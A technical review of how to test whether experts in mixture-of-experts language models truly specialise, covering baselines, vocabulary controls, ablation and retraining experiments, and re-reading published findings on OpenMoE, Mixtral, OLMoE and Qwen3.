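Roller and colleagues proposed hash routing in 2021 as an alternative to a learned router, and the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4 use it. A hash ignores context, but it still scores above the shuffled-label floor when domains use different words. It is a fairly weak baseline because each expert receives thousands of unrelated token types, whose differences partly cancel out. A stricter baseline would record the K experts that the real router most often picks for each token type in half of the text, then use that table to route the other half. If the real router scores higher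 than the table, it is probably using context.

Besides the experiment with "apple" in gpt-oss-20b, there is some other evidence that routing depends on more than the token. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compared the experts that a Qwen model used when it was about to produce the same end-of-message marker. The routes still identified which of ten competition mathematics problems the model had been solving, with less than 5% leakage between problems. This is weaker evidence against a hash than it first appears, because the paper records the route before the model emits the marker. The router was therefore processing the preceding token, which may have differed between problems.

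### Vocabulary that looks like a domain

The layer in the first example could reach 0.193 nats by routing on token type alone, without learning anything about code as a subject. Suppose it sends operators, brackets and digits to expert 1 and ordinary words to expert 2. If the first group makes up 80% of the tokens in code and 20% in prose, the counts match those in the table, and the domain pattern comes from the difference in vocabulary.

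To control for this, one can calculate mutual information separately for each token type and average the results:

$$I(\text{expert}; \text{domain} \mid \text{token}) = \sum_{v} p(v)\, I_v$$

where p(v) is the share of tokens that are of type v and I_v is the mutual information among those tokens alone. For the router just described, this is zero, because a bracket goes to expert 1 in both domains. A positive value means that the same token goes to different experts depending on where it occurs.

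The control needs a lot of data. The chance formula applies to each token type separately, so the floor grows roughly in proportion to the number of types. With OLMoE's vocabulary of about 50,000, the floor for Hou and Yurtsever's test texts would be about 0.16 nats, more than the 0.141 they measured without the control. The formula overestimates the floor for very rare types, but the problem is still serious. It is better to use a few hundred types that are common in every domain, and to re-estimate the floor by shuffling whole texts.

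*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* applied a similar control to its sets of neurons by using only token types found in all of its text groups. These shared tokens accounted for part of the overlap between domains. But the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap mostly remained, so vocabulary does not explain all of it. The test compared neurons, so it is only indirect evidence that the same is true of expert choice.

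Holding the token fixed also doesn't control for the words around it. Attention mixes information from nearby words into a comma's hidden state before the comma reaches the router, so commas in code and prose may go to different experts because of those words rather than the subject of the text. Comparing identical short phrases in different documents would help separate these explanations.

Text format can mislead in the same way. When content or language was the same, two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67% of their important neurons on average, and two samples of free text shared 61%. A multiple-choice sample and a free-text sample shared only 35%. Comparing multiple-choice mathematics with ordinary history articles would therefore measure format as well as subject.

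Low mutual information with domain labels doesn't rule out other kinds of specialisation. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing less well when they kept fewer features per token, which suggests that each routing choice depends on many features together. A handful of domain labels will miss most of those features.

### What the hidden states already explain

An untrained router matters as a baseline because, as noted for upcycled models, even random weights give similar scores to similar hidden states. The bound that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove makes this precise. Let W be the router's matrix, with one row per expert, and let u_s and u_t be the hidden states of two tokens. Let Π keep only the directions in which hidden states vary most, and let Π⊥ keep all the others. Then

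$$\|W(u_s - u_t)\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(u_s - u_t)\| \;+\; \|W\Pi^{\perp}(u_s - u_t)\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' raw scores. On the right, ‖WΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch any vector in the main directions. If the last term is small, two tokens that are close in the main directions must have similar scores. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into two parts and applies the triangle inequality, so the bound holds for any matrix, trained or random.

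They confirmed this in the middle layers of five models, using all pairs of tokens in 16 sequences of web text. They also compared whole sequences, 100 from a web corpus and 100 from a mathematics corpus. The more similar two sequences' average hidden states were, the more similar their use of experts.

From this they infer that specialisation is a property of how the model represents text, not of the routing architecture. They describe similarity of hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert use. Their own results contradict the claim that it is necessary, since tokens with different hidden states often had similar scores. The claim that it is sufficient holds for raw scores but less well for the experts selected. When they kept only the main 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, most tokens still had the same top expert, but more than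 40% got a different sixth expert. Small differences that they treat as a remainder in their proposition can therefore change which lower-ranked experts are selected.

A stronger objection is that the same hidden states allow very different amounts of specialisation. Suppose they vary independently in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that code and prose differ in only one direction, where their averages are +2 and −2. With two experts and one active per token, a router that uses only that direction sends 98% of tokens to their own domain's expert, and the mutual information is 0.58 nats. A router with random weights typically depends only slightly on that direction. It splits one domain about 58 to 42 between the experts and the other about 42 to 58, and the mutual information is 0.013 nats. Both routers satisfy the proposition. If the averages were +20 and −20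 instead, the random router would also reach 0.58 nats, and most of the pattern would indeed come from the representation.

How much the router adds must therefore be measured at each layer against the untrained baseline, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick didn't run. They do note that the weights of trained routers, unlike random matrices, line up with the main directions of the hidden states. When they shuffled or reversed the words of a text, the routers' highest gate scores fell. Their theory that a balancing loss makes the router ignore what all tokens share also implies that the router itself contributes to specialisation.

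The representation also depends on the training recipe. Hidden states in later layers contain the outputs of earlier experts, which learned from tokens that load balancing helped assign to them. A pattern that scores no higher than the untrained baseline may therefore still be a training artefact that acts through the hidden states.

### A corpus with a known good division

These baselines all show what routing looks like without learned specialisation. For their MoE Routing Testbed, published in April 2026, Falke and colleagues instead built a corpus for which they could specify a good division among experts.

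The corpus is the eight-language Wikipedia mix described earlier, with equal amounts of German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The standard test model has a single layer, four experts for each language and 270 million parameters. To decide which tokens belong to a language, the researchers trained a classifier without attention, so it judged each token alone. It was right 79% of the time. They treated the tokens it classified correctly with the most confidence as language-specific, and the others, such as digits and punctuation, as generic.

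Their reference router restricts each language-specific token to the four experts reserved for its language and lets generic tokens go to any expert. With about half the tokens in each group, it had a lower prediction loss than any learned router they tested. They call it an upper bound, but it is only the best router in the comparison.

They then score learned routers on two measures:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{d}\, q_{i,d}, \qquad \text{utilisation} = \sum_{i} \min\!\left(\text{load}_i, \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

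where q_{i,d} is the share of expert i's language-specific tokens that come from language d. Both have a maximum of 1. With eight languages, an expert's largest share can't fall below one eighth, so a router with no preference has a purity of about 0.125. Utilisation is also 0.125 if every token uses the same four experts. Purity counts all experts equally, and an expert that receives a single token is perfectly pure, which is a good reason to report the two numbers together.

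These measures quantify the earlier point that prediction loss tracks the trade-off on this corpus but not on ordinary data. Across the 98 configurations, the rank correlation between prediction loss and a combined score for purity and utilisation was −0.80 on this corpus (better scores went with lower loss) and only −0.28 on Dolma 3.

They compared four balancing methods and found that the balancing window matters more than the method. The four were a balancing loss, a bias, an auction algorithm that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens, and Sinkhorn routing, which repeatedly rescales the scores until the load is nearly even. The auction had the best utilisation, as expected, but all four worked well with a wide window. The bias was hard to adjust. It balanced the load equally well over a certain range of step sizes but quickly stopped working outside that range.

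Capacity limits, which cap the number of tokens per expert, removed the advantage of a wide window. Stricter limits lowered the highest purity that any configuration reached. Under strict limits, strong balancing over a small window gave the lowest prediction loss, because only an even local load avoided dropping tokens. A wide window in a recipe is therefore weaker evidence that experts could specialise if the recipe also dropped many tokens.

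The main pattern also held with seven languages or 40 experts, so it didn't depend on a perfect match between languages and groups of experts. With the experts split into smaller ones, the best models had a less even load. The larger models, trained on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, have no purity scores because that corpus has no reference division. Their utilisation was about 0.96 with every window.

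The testbed's clean domains also limit what we can conclude from its purity scores. Falke and colleagues chose languages with different scripts so that single tokens would reveal the domain, and they calculate purity only on tokens that do. A router that sorted tokens by script and ignored context could score close to 1. The vocabulary control would be of little use, because the languages share few tokens other than generic ones. The testbed provides good evidence about which recipes let a router separate distinct kinds of tokens, but subjects written in the same language, such as law and medicine, would be a harder test.

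## Testing a pattern by removing experts or retraining

Expert frequencies and mutual information show where tokens go, but finding out whether the choice of expert affects the model's predictions, or which training choice produced the routing, requires an intervention. The easiest is to switch off an expert in the trained model. Giving its tokens to a comparable expert or forcing tokens along a different route takes more work. Retraining with one choice changed takes the most work, but it is the only intervention that directly shows the effects of that choice.

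### Switching an expert off

Researchers switch experts off in two ways, which I will call zeroing and blocking. Zeroing lets the router select the expert but replaces its output with zero, which measures what the expert contributed. Blocking makes the router choose from the remaining experts, which measures how well the next choice can replace the blocked one. DeepSeekMoE's removal tests use blocking. In the earlier example of the token "More", zeroing expert 1 leaves only 0.22 times the output of expert 2, while blocking it means experts 2 and 3 run.

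Suppose an expert processes 40% of code tokens and 4% of prose tokens, and zeroing it raises the loss by 0.20 nats on code and 0.02 on prose. The increase is ten times larger on code, but in both domains it is 0.5 nats per token that used the expert. The gap between domains therefore reflects only how often each one uses the expert, which was already known from the routing frequencies. This makes the increase per affected token more informative than the increase per domain.

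Comparisons between models need the same correction. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, measured specialisation in small models by how much the loss rose when they zeroed each expert. The loss rose more in models with fewer experts. But with four active experts per token, an average expert processes 25% of tokens in a layer of 16 experts and only 3% in a layer of 128, so removing it affects eight times as many tokens in the smaller layer. Removing an expert also raised the loss less in models trained with dropout, which randomly deletes parts of the network's outputs during training. Jha and colleagues interpret this as less specialisation, though a model trained with dropout may simply be less sensitive to missing outputs.

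### A causal audit of OLMoE

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. In OLMoE-1B-7B, they zeroed the active experts with the highest gate scores at one token position and measured the change in loss on the next token. They repeated this at 500 positions for each combination of layer and number of experts removed, using Wikipedia text. The table gives the average increase in nats for four of the six layers, numbered from 0 to 15:

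| Experts removed (of 8) | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The increases at layer 15 have a heavy tail. With seven experts removed, the median increase was below 0.02 nats even there, but at one position in 20 it was 2.6 nats or more. Those positions contribute at least 0.13 nats of the 0.431-nat average. A test on a few dozen tokens could easily miss them.

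Engmann and colleagues attribute the small effects in earlier layers to redundancy. Duplication among the active experts can't fully explain them, because the removals left only the expert with the lowest gate score. More likely, the residual connection and the other layers supply most of what the prediction needs. The audit also missed some of the damage, because it recorded only the prediction at the altered position, and an altered hidden state at layer 0 can also affect later tokens through attention. No attention follows layer 15, so the audit captured all the damage there.

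Their main test used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked the experts active at a token by one of four statistics: how often the router picks the expert, its average gate score when picked, the size of its activations and how much those activations vary. They then zeroed the top-ranked expert, restored it and zeroed the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic predicts importance, removing the top-ranked expert should do more damage. They found no reliable difference in any of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, each tested at 200 positions.

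As a control, they ranked experts by their gate scores on the token itself. This gave one significant result, an average difference in damage of 0.231 standard deviations at OLMoE's last layer, which they take as evidence that their test was sensitive enough. Variation in activations gave a similar difference, 0.222, at the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. They discarded that result because a second, rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.036, above their corrected threshold of 0.01. The control also missed that threshold on the rank-based test, with a p-value of 0.019, so the contrast between the two results is weaker than it looks.

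The audit is therefore better at ruling out strong predictors than weak ones. It also measures damage per token served, so load may still predict total damage. If removing an expert adds 0.05 nats of loss to each token it serves, average loss over all tokens rises by 0.010 nats when the expert serves 20% of tokens and by 0.0025 nats when it serves 5%.

### Comparing with an equally busy expert

Removing any part of a network can harm it, so removal tests need a comparison. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compared removing the 10% of expert neurons most important to a domain with removing a random 10%. Targeted removal gave the lower score in 94 of 96 domain-task pairs. It brought code and mathematics scores close to zero, while random removal lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points.

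A single random expert is a poor comparison because experts vary so much in importance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found that removing one important expert from a language model lowered its GSM8K accuracy about as much as removing the 70 least important experts, 27% of the total. A random expert may also process few of the test tokens. Several experts in the same layer, with the same load on the test text and similar gate scores, make a better comparison.

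One can also send the suspected expert's tokens to one of these comparison experts at the same weight. If predictions barely get worse, the two experts are nearly interchangeable on those tokens. A large increase in loss is harder to interpret, because the replacement's output may itself worsen predictions on tokens it never trained on.

### Removing the experts behind a fact

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts that a model needs to recall a particular fact. They put the same questions to GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 12 to 42 languages and used the fact that the models often answered correctly in only some of them. For each question, they followed these steps:

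1. Average each expert's output weight over all tokens of the question and answer in each language, and subtract its usual weight in that language.
2. Exclude the first and last few layers, and experts that rank among the most heavily weighted for many questions.
3. Keep up to 25 experts with clearly higher weights in the languages where the model answered correctly.
4. Block those experts together and ask the question again in every language.

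On average they blocked about 20 of GLM's 5,760 experts and 17 of Qwen3's 6,144. The table shows how often correct answers became wrong and wrong answers became correct:

| Experts blocked | GLM, correct to wrong | GLM, wrong to correct | Qwen3, correct to wrong | Qwen3, wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
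| A random set of the same size | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

The random sets show that the models usually still work after losing this many experts. The shuffled sets, found for another question, show that the method mostly did not select experts that are needed for any factual question.

Neither baseline controls for how much weight the router gave the blocked experts on the question. The method selects experts with high weights on that question, while a random expert may hardly have run. A stricter comparison would block experts with equally high weights that did not distinguish correct from wrong answers. It would also help to find the experts in half the languages and block them in the other half. Bandarkar and colleagues say the experts may support a step in retrieving the fact without storing it.

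### Why balance makes a small effect ambiguous

An even load limits how many tokens each expert can process, which can force experts to duplicate skills. With 8 of 64 experts active, each expert processes 12.5% of tokens, so at least two experts have to learn a skill that 25% of tokens need, or some of those tokens go without it. Blocking one of the two may then do little harm because the other takes over. A small effect can therefore mean that the expert does nothing special or that another expert can replace it.

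Two papers attribute redundancy in real models to load balancing. *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) claims that load balancing typically fills a pool of experts with near-duplicates, and finds much redundancy among the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But it doesn't compare that model with a version trained under different balancing, so it can't establish that balancing caused the redundancy. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* provides better evidence because it compares training methods, but the expert outputs it measured were nearly perpendicular with or without the standard balancing loss.

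If removing an expert has no effect, the expert may have no function, or another expert may compensate for its absence. Removing similar experts together can distinguish these cases. Suppose blocking expert A or expert B alone doesn't change the loss, but blocking both raises it by 0.3 nats. Each compensates for the loss of the other, which testing them singly would have missed. A layer of 64 experts has 2,016 pairs to test, so it makes sense to start with experts that receive similar tokens or produce similar outputs.

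Bandarkar and colleagues think that some answers became correct after blocking because the model used such alternative routes. They argue that some of their ablations may also have failed because the model used substitutes. But blocking random sets of experts produced these gains almost as often, and answers varied by 1–2% between runs even without blocking, so any disturbance might tip a few uncertain answers. Blocking also worked much less well on facts the model knew in more than 80% of languages. This suggests alternative routes more strongly, but it could also mean that the method finds the right experts less reliably when it has few wrong answers for comparison.

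### Forcing a different route

Removing an expert changes the hidden states that later layers receive, so their routers may choose different experts. The damage therefore comes from both the lost output and the rerouting. To separate the two, one can record the later layers' expert choices in the original model, then remove the expert and run the model again with those choices fixed. If the loss changes much less than when the routers choose freely, most of the damage came from rerouting.

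Researchers can also test a grouping directly by choosing which experts process each token. If a layer appears to separate code from prose, they can send code tokens to the experts that similar prose tokens normally use, keeping the number of experts and their weights the same. Setting the balancing bias to zero is a milder version of this test. Forcing the router to use supposedly useful experts is less reliable. When Bandarkar and colleagues raised the router scores of the experts they had found, answers did not improve, possibly because earlier layers had not supplied the features those experts needed.

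Removing experts shows which ones a finished model depends on, but training may have created that dependence. If load balancing sent code to one expert during training, removing that expert will hurt performance on code, whether or not the data alone would have led to a code expert.

### Retraining with one choice changed

In a matched comparison, researchers test whether a pattern is a training artefact by training two versions of a model that differ only in the choice suspected of causing it. Both versions start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. Repeating the comparison with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

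In Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, small models with 16 experts show how large that variation can be. Each run changed one thing from a reference run. The difference in predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions:

| Change | Difference in predictions | Routing decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 0.350 | not comparable |
| New data order | 0.512 | 96% |
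| One weight changed by the smallest possible amount | 0.283 | 93% |
| Balancing, capacity or both counted per machine | 0.282 | 95% |

A tiny change to one weight eventually altered 93% of routing decisions. Tokens whose scores for two experts were nearly tied switched first, and those switches then changed what the experts learned. Comparing two recipes therefore still requires several seeds, even when both start from the same weights. The share of tokens that changed experts is also a poor way to compare recipes, because almost any change produces a high number.

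The last row doesn't contradict the evidence that a narrow window suppresses domain experts, because Xin trained on only 20 million tokens of educational web text and measured differences between individual predictions and routes, not specialisation by domain. A matched comparison should compute a statistic such as routing mutual information for each recipe on the same held-out text, then compare the gap between recipes with the spread between seeds.

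The same applies to prediction loss. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li and colleagues trained one mixture-of-experts setting with five seeds, and the standard deviation of the loss was about 0.01 on most kinds of text and 0.05 on code. With five seeds per recipe and a deviation of 0.01, the gap between two recipes' average losses has to be about 0.013 to exceed twice its standard error. DeepSeek reported that batch-wide balancing lowered loss by 0.005, although its models were larger and may have varied less across seeds.

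### Matching experts across runs

Mutual information doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered, but checking whether a particular expert reappears in a separately trained model requires matching the two models' experts. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, under certain conditions, two layers that compute the same function have the same experts, possibly in a different order. Under these conditions, the router rows for matching experts differ at most by a vector that is the same for every expert. To compare separately trained models, they reorder the experts and then align the neurons inside each one.

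To match experts from two runs by routing, one can score every pair by the similarity of the tokens they receive, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *PRISM* (2026) did this for a vision model, and similar groups of experts reappeared across seeds, but with different expert numbers.

Because the procedure selects for agreement, it will find some even between unrelated runs. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) recommends choosing the pairing once, on separate calibration data. If the recipes have different numbers of experts, one-to-one matching can't pair every expert. An alternative from *Beyond Routing* (2026) is to cluster the experts from ten runs by how they represent the same inputs and see which clusters recur.

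### What small runs can say about large models

The comparison takes relatively little compute at small scale. Falke and colleagues trained their 98 small models on about 10.5 billion tokens each, or about a trillion in total. Their larger model had 16 times as many active parameters and processed twice that total in a single run. Their purity and utilisation scores settled after 25–30% of training. Jha and colleagues likewise found that by the end of training, more than 95% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, though small changes could still add up over many checkpoints.

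Small runs are most convincing when the suspected mechanism doesn't depend on size. A narrow balancing window penalises domain experts in a layer of any width, and widening it helped the larger model too. Small runs are less reliable for predicting how much a design choice matters. The best degree of balance in the testbed changed with expert size, and a one-layer model can't show the differences that Falke and colleagues found between early and late layers. A small model may also learn too little about law and medicine to benefit from separating them.

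Continuing to train a released model avoids some of these limits, but the effects of early choices persist in the weights, as the experiments on changing the balancing window showed. If a short continuation leaves a pattern unchanged, the original recipe may still have caused it.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on which part of a pattern needs explaining. Chen and Yao found almost no unused experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and load balancing is a likely cause. Only retraining the model with a different recipe could show whether balancing also affected the separation they measured between Wikipedia text and code.

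| Observed pattern | Suspected cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| All domains use the experts about equally | Narrow balancing window | Retrain with a wide window from the start |
| Domain pattern only among the experts that ran | Balancing bias or capacity limit | Select the top K again from the saved gate scores |
| Blocks of experts that run together | Restricted groups | Select again without groups; if the blocks remain, retrain without groups |
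| An expert stops running late in a sequence | Capacity filled in order of arrival | Compare the experts picked and run at each position |
| Clean domain split in an upcycled model | Hidden states inherited from the dense model | Compare with an untrained router on the same hidden states |
| Separate experts for code and prose | Different vocabulary | Compare the same tokens and short phrases in both |
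| No generalists among the routed experts | Shared expert or balancing loss | Retrain without one of them, keeping active parameters equal |
| Purer experts in a model with more of them | Smaller active fraction | Compare purity with its ceiling; retrain with K/N fixed |
| Removing a domain expert does little | Substitutes, or no special function | Remove similar experts together and compare with equally busy ones |
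| A grouping found in one trained model | Chance in the starting weights | Retrain with new seeds and match the experts |

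## Published claims of specialisation, re-read

Researchers have reported experts that specialise in punctuation, single tokens, whole domains and Java code. Others doubt that experts specialise in anything a person would recognise. Some of these claims hold up when we check the training recipe and how specialisation was measured, but others reflect the recipe more than the data.

### ST-MoE and the missing language experts

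In 2022, Zoph and colleagues reported that their ST-MoE models had experts for punctuation and for proper names, but none for particular languages. This does not necessarily mean that a model gains more from separating parts of a sentence than from separating languages.

A narrow balancing window could produce the same result, because it penalises experts that specialise in a language much more than experts that specialise in punctuation or names. This is because a language fills whole documents, while punctuation and names occur in most sequences. Falke and colleagues' small models separated eight languages when the window was wide, so separating languages can be useful, at least when their scripts differ.

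The findings of punctuation and name experts hold up under this check, because a balancing loss can make some groupings easier to keep than others but can't single out commas. We can't be sure why ST-MoE found no language experts without knowing the window over which it balances load, though the training recipe is the more likely explanation.

### OpenMoE and routing by token

Two years later, OpenMoE found that code, books and web text used the model's experts about equally, but individual tokens did not. The tokens "ed" and "an" each went mostly to a few fixed experts, whatever the surrounding text. One expert favoured "has", "have" and "had", and another "can", "will" and "would". The expert that maths and code used most favoured "=" and line breaks. The paper concluded that the model routes by token identity instead of meaning, and called this context-independent specialisation. It also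 reported fairly clear preferences for natural languages, which fits this conclusion because different languages mostly use different tokens.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick disputed this in 2026. They followed the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b, and also placed a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one. In both tests, the two contexts shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. They expect this from any well-trained model, because a hidden state depends mostly on its own token at first and more on context in later layers. They attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training.

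Insufficient training can't be the whole explanation. An OpenMoE model scored only 27.4% on MMLU when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But OpenMoE's developers found the same token pattern in DeepSeekMoE, which scored 45.5% on that test. A narrow balancing window may also have contributed.

The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because OpenMoE's plots show averages over a corpus, while the gpt-oss-20b test compares particular contexts. Suppose a router sends "an" to expert 5 in 90% of its uses in novels and 60% of its uses in code. Averaged over both, "an" would go mostly to expert 5, even though its routing depends on context. The gpt-oss-20b test covers only one word and one sentence, so it shows that routing can depend on context but not how much it usually does.

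OpenMoE also claims that the model fixes its routing very early in training. The tokens it tracked kept nearly the same experts from one checkpoint to the next, even after the share of code in the training data fell from 52% to 20% and the training objective changed. OLMoE supports a weaker version of this claim. After about 20 billion of its 5.1 trillion training tokens, up to 60% of its expert choices matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 40% of training, about 80% matched, so a fifth or more had yet to change. The first layer settled much more slowly than the others.

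### Mixtral against OLMoE

Mixtral's developers reported in 2024 that its routing depended on syntax but hardly on domain. Later that year, Muennighoff and colleagues calculated the share of each domain's tokens that the router sent to each expert in Mixtral and OLMoE. If a router ignored the domain and used all experts equally, this share would be 25% in Mixtral and 12.5% in OLMoE.

Each of Mixtral's experts processed close to 25% of the tokens in every layer and domain, which is the share even routing would give. In OLMoE the even share is 12.5%, and many experts processed much more or much less than that on distinctive sources such as scientific papers from arXiv and code from GitHub. One expert in OLMoE's first layer processed nearly every arXiv token. On C4, a general web crawl, OLMoE used its experts much more evenly.

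Because both models went through the same measurement, the contrast is probably real. But they differ in at least four ways that could explain it:

| Difference | Mixtral | OLMoE | Who suggests it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | reportedly upcycled from Mistral 7B | trained from scratch | Muennighoff and colleagues; Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick |
| Balancing window | unknown | "one batch", which is ambiguous | Qiu and colleagues |
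| Active experts | 2 of 8 | 8 of 64 | Herbst and colleagues, for how clearly neurons represent concepts |
| Training tokens | unknown | 5.1 trillion | Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, but only for OpenMoE |

The amount of training is the weakest explanation, because much of OLMoE's routing had settled after 20 billion tokens, and Mixtral almost certainly trained on far more than that.

The number of experts can't explain the contrast through arithmetic alone. With an even load, each Mixtral expert processes 25% of all tokens, so one expert could take every token of any domain that makes up less than a quarter of the corpus. Averaging over several narrow experts wouldn't hide a preference as strong as the one in OLMoE's first layer either, where one of the 64 experts handles nearly every arXiv token. That expert fills one of each token's eight slots, and the other 63 share the remaining seven. If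 the 64 were merged at random into eight large experts, the one containing it would receive about 22% of arXiv's slots, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. In Mixtral, where each token has two slots, that would correspond to an expert that handles 44% of arXiv tokens instead of 25%, a difference large enough to have stood out. A router trained with eight experts may behave differently from a merged one, so the number of experts could still affect specialisation by changing what the model learns.

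The balancing window is the explanation with the best experimental support. Qiu and colleagues trained models from scratch with many small experts, and got similarly flat domain profiles just by using a narrow window. A model can therefore show Mixtral's pattern without upcycling or large experts. The explanation depends on Mixtral having used a narrow window too, which is a reasonable assumption given the software of the time.

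Mixtral also has weak preferences for particular tokens. The OpenMoE paper applied its token test to Mixtral and did not find the pattern seen in OpenMoE and DeepSeekMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise found that OLMoE's experts specialise more by vocabulary than Mixtral's do. A narrow window would have left such preferences nearly intact, so upcycling, in which the experts start as copies, is a better candidate explanation. These results also weaken the original claim about syntax, which remains undecided.

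Upcycling is also an incomplete explanation. Copying the experts shouldn't by itself erase domain differences, because the hidden states inherited from the dense model already contain them. Upcycling combined with a narrow balancing window would explain more of the evidence, because the balancing loss would start to remove domain differences from the routing before the copied experts had begun to diverge. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

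Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a dense model with a billion parameters into one with eight experts, two of them active, as in Mixtral, and trained a matching model from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up in quality after 500 billion tokens. Comparing how the two models use their experts across domains would isolate the effect of upcycling, and repeating the comparison with a wide window would show whether the two causes reinforce each other.

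Mixtral's lack of domain experts is most likely an artefact of its training recipe, but the exact cause is undecided. The starting point, the window and the number of experts are all recipe choices that could be responsible. Mixtral's undisclosed training data could also have contributed. If the recipe is responsible, the lack of domain experts is poor evidence that language models would not benefit from them.

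### What OLMoE's experts respond to

OLMoE's domain experts are harder to attribute to load balancing, because a balancing loss can suppress a separation between domains but uses no information about domains that could create one. The model's load also varies as expected if training evened it out over the whole mixture but not within each domain. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, a perfectly even load gives an unweighted balancing loss of 8. They measured 9.1 on C4, 13.9 on GitHub and 14.5 on Wikipedia. The load was nearly even on general web text, which makes up 95% of the training data, and much less even on GitHub and Wikipedia.

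The arXiv papers in OLMoE's training data average about 13,600 tokens, ten times as long as the code files, so a single paper can fill several training sequences. A load-balancing window of one or a few sequences would therefore penalise an arXiv expert more than almost any other. OLMoE developed one anyway, so either its window was fairly wide or the next-token objective strongly favoured the separation.

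These experts may still respond to vocabulary more than to subject. Muennighoff and colleagues measured this by counting how often each expert was the router's top choice for each token. In a middle layer they found experts for religious words, for days and sporting events, for place names and for family members. Another was often chosen for units and measurements such as "GHz" and "sq", and it received many tokens from both arXiv and GitHub. The expert for family words was among those that received the most tokens from books. They conclude that vocabulary and domain specialisation are closely linked.

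Vocabulary can't fully explain the routing. If first-layer routing depended only on the token, the expert that handles nearly every arXiv token would also handle "the", "of" and commas everywhere else. It would then carry a heavy load on web text too, where the load across OLMoE's experts is much more even. So the router must send many common words to this expert in papers and to other experts on web pages. It can do this because attention has already mixed some context into each token's representation. The relevant context could be the subject or the LaTeX formatting, and the routing frequencies don't separate the two.

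In later layers, OLMoE's expert choice depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the one it had just read. An expert may therefore look incoherent in a list of its input tokens, even though those tokens all lead to similar predictions.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks rather than acting as domain specialists or token processors. They describe one expert in OLMoE that completes chemical and biological suffixes. As evidence for their view, they sorted the vocabulary by meaning into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. In late layers, the words that experts promoted differed from the average far more with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

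That comparison is weaker than it looks, because even an expert for a broad domain would tend to score higher with more clusters. Splitting each of the 10 large clusters into smaller ones can raise the measured divergence or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. In practice this rule is approximate, since separately computed clusters nest only roughly. The individual descriptions are useful evidence, but the claim that experts perform tasks instead of serving domains remains undecided.

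### Experts for Java and geometry

All of these studies count which tokens an expert receives. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measured what each expert adds to the layer's output. They studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, eight active and none shared. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder that breaks the output down into about a million features.

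The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the activation of each feature splits exactly into one part per expert:

$$a_{\ell,t} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_t} \tilde{s}_{i,t}\, w_\ell^{\top}\, \mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + b_\ell$$

Here a_ℓ,t is the activation of feature ℓ on token t, w_ℓ is the direction that detects the feature, b_ℓ is a constant and s̃ is the rescaled gate score. If three experts contribute 3, 1 and −0.5 to a feature, the method drops the negative contribution and gives the first expert a 75% share. Zhuo and colleagues averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominating a feature if its share was at least 20%.

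In each layer, between 57% and 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert. Uneven gate scores do not fully explain this, because in layer 30 the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51% of the total, while the largest gate score averaged 23%.

They then asked GPT-5.5 to describe samples of the features that each expert dominates in layer 30, and to judge how many fit a theme:

| Expert | Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share of other experts' features |
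|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

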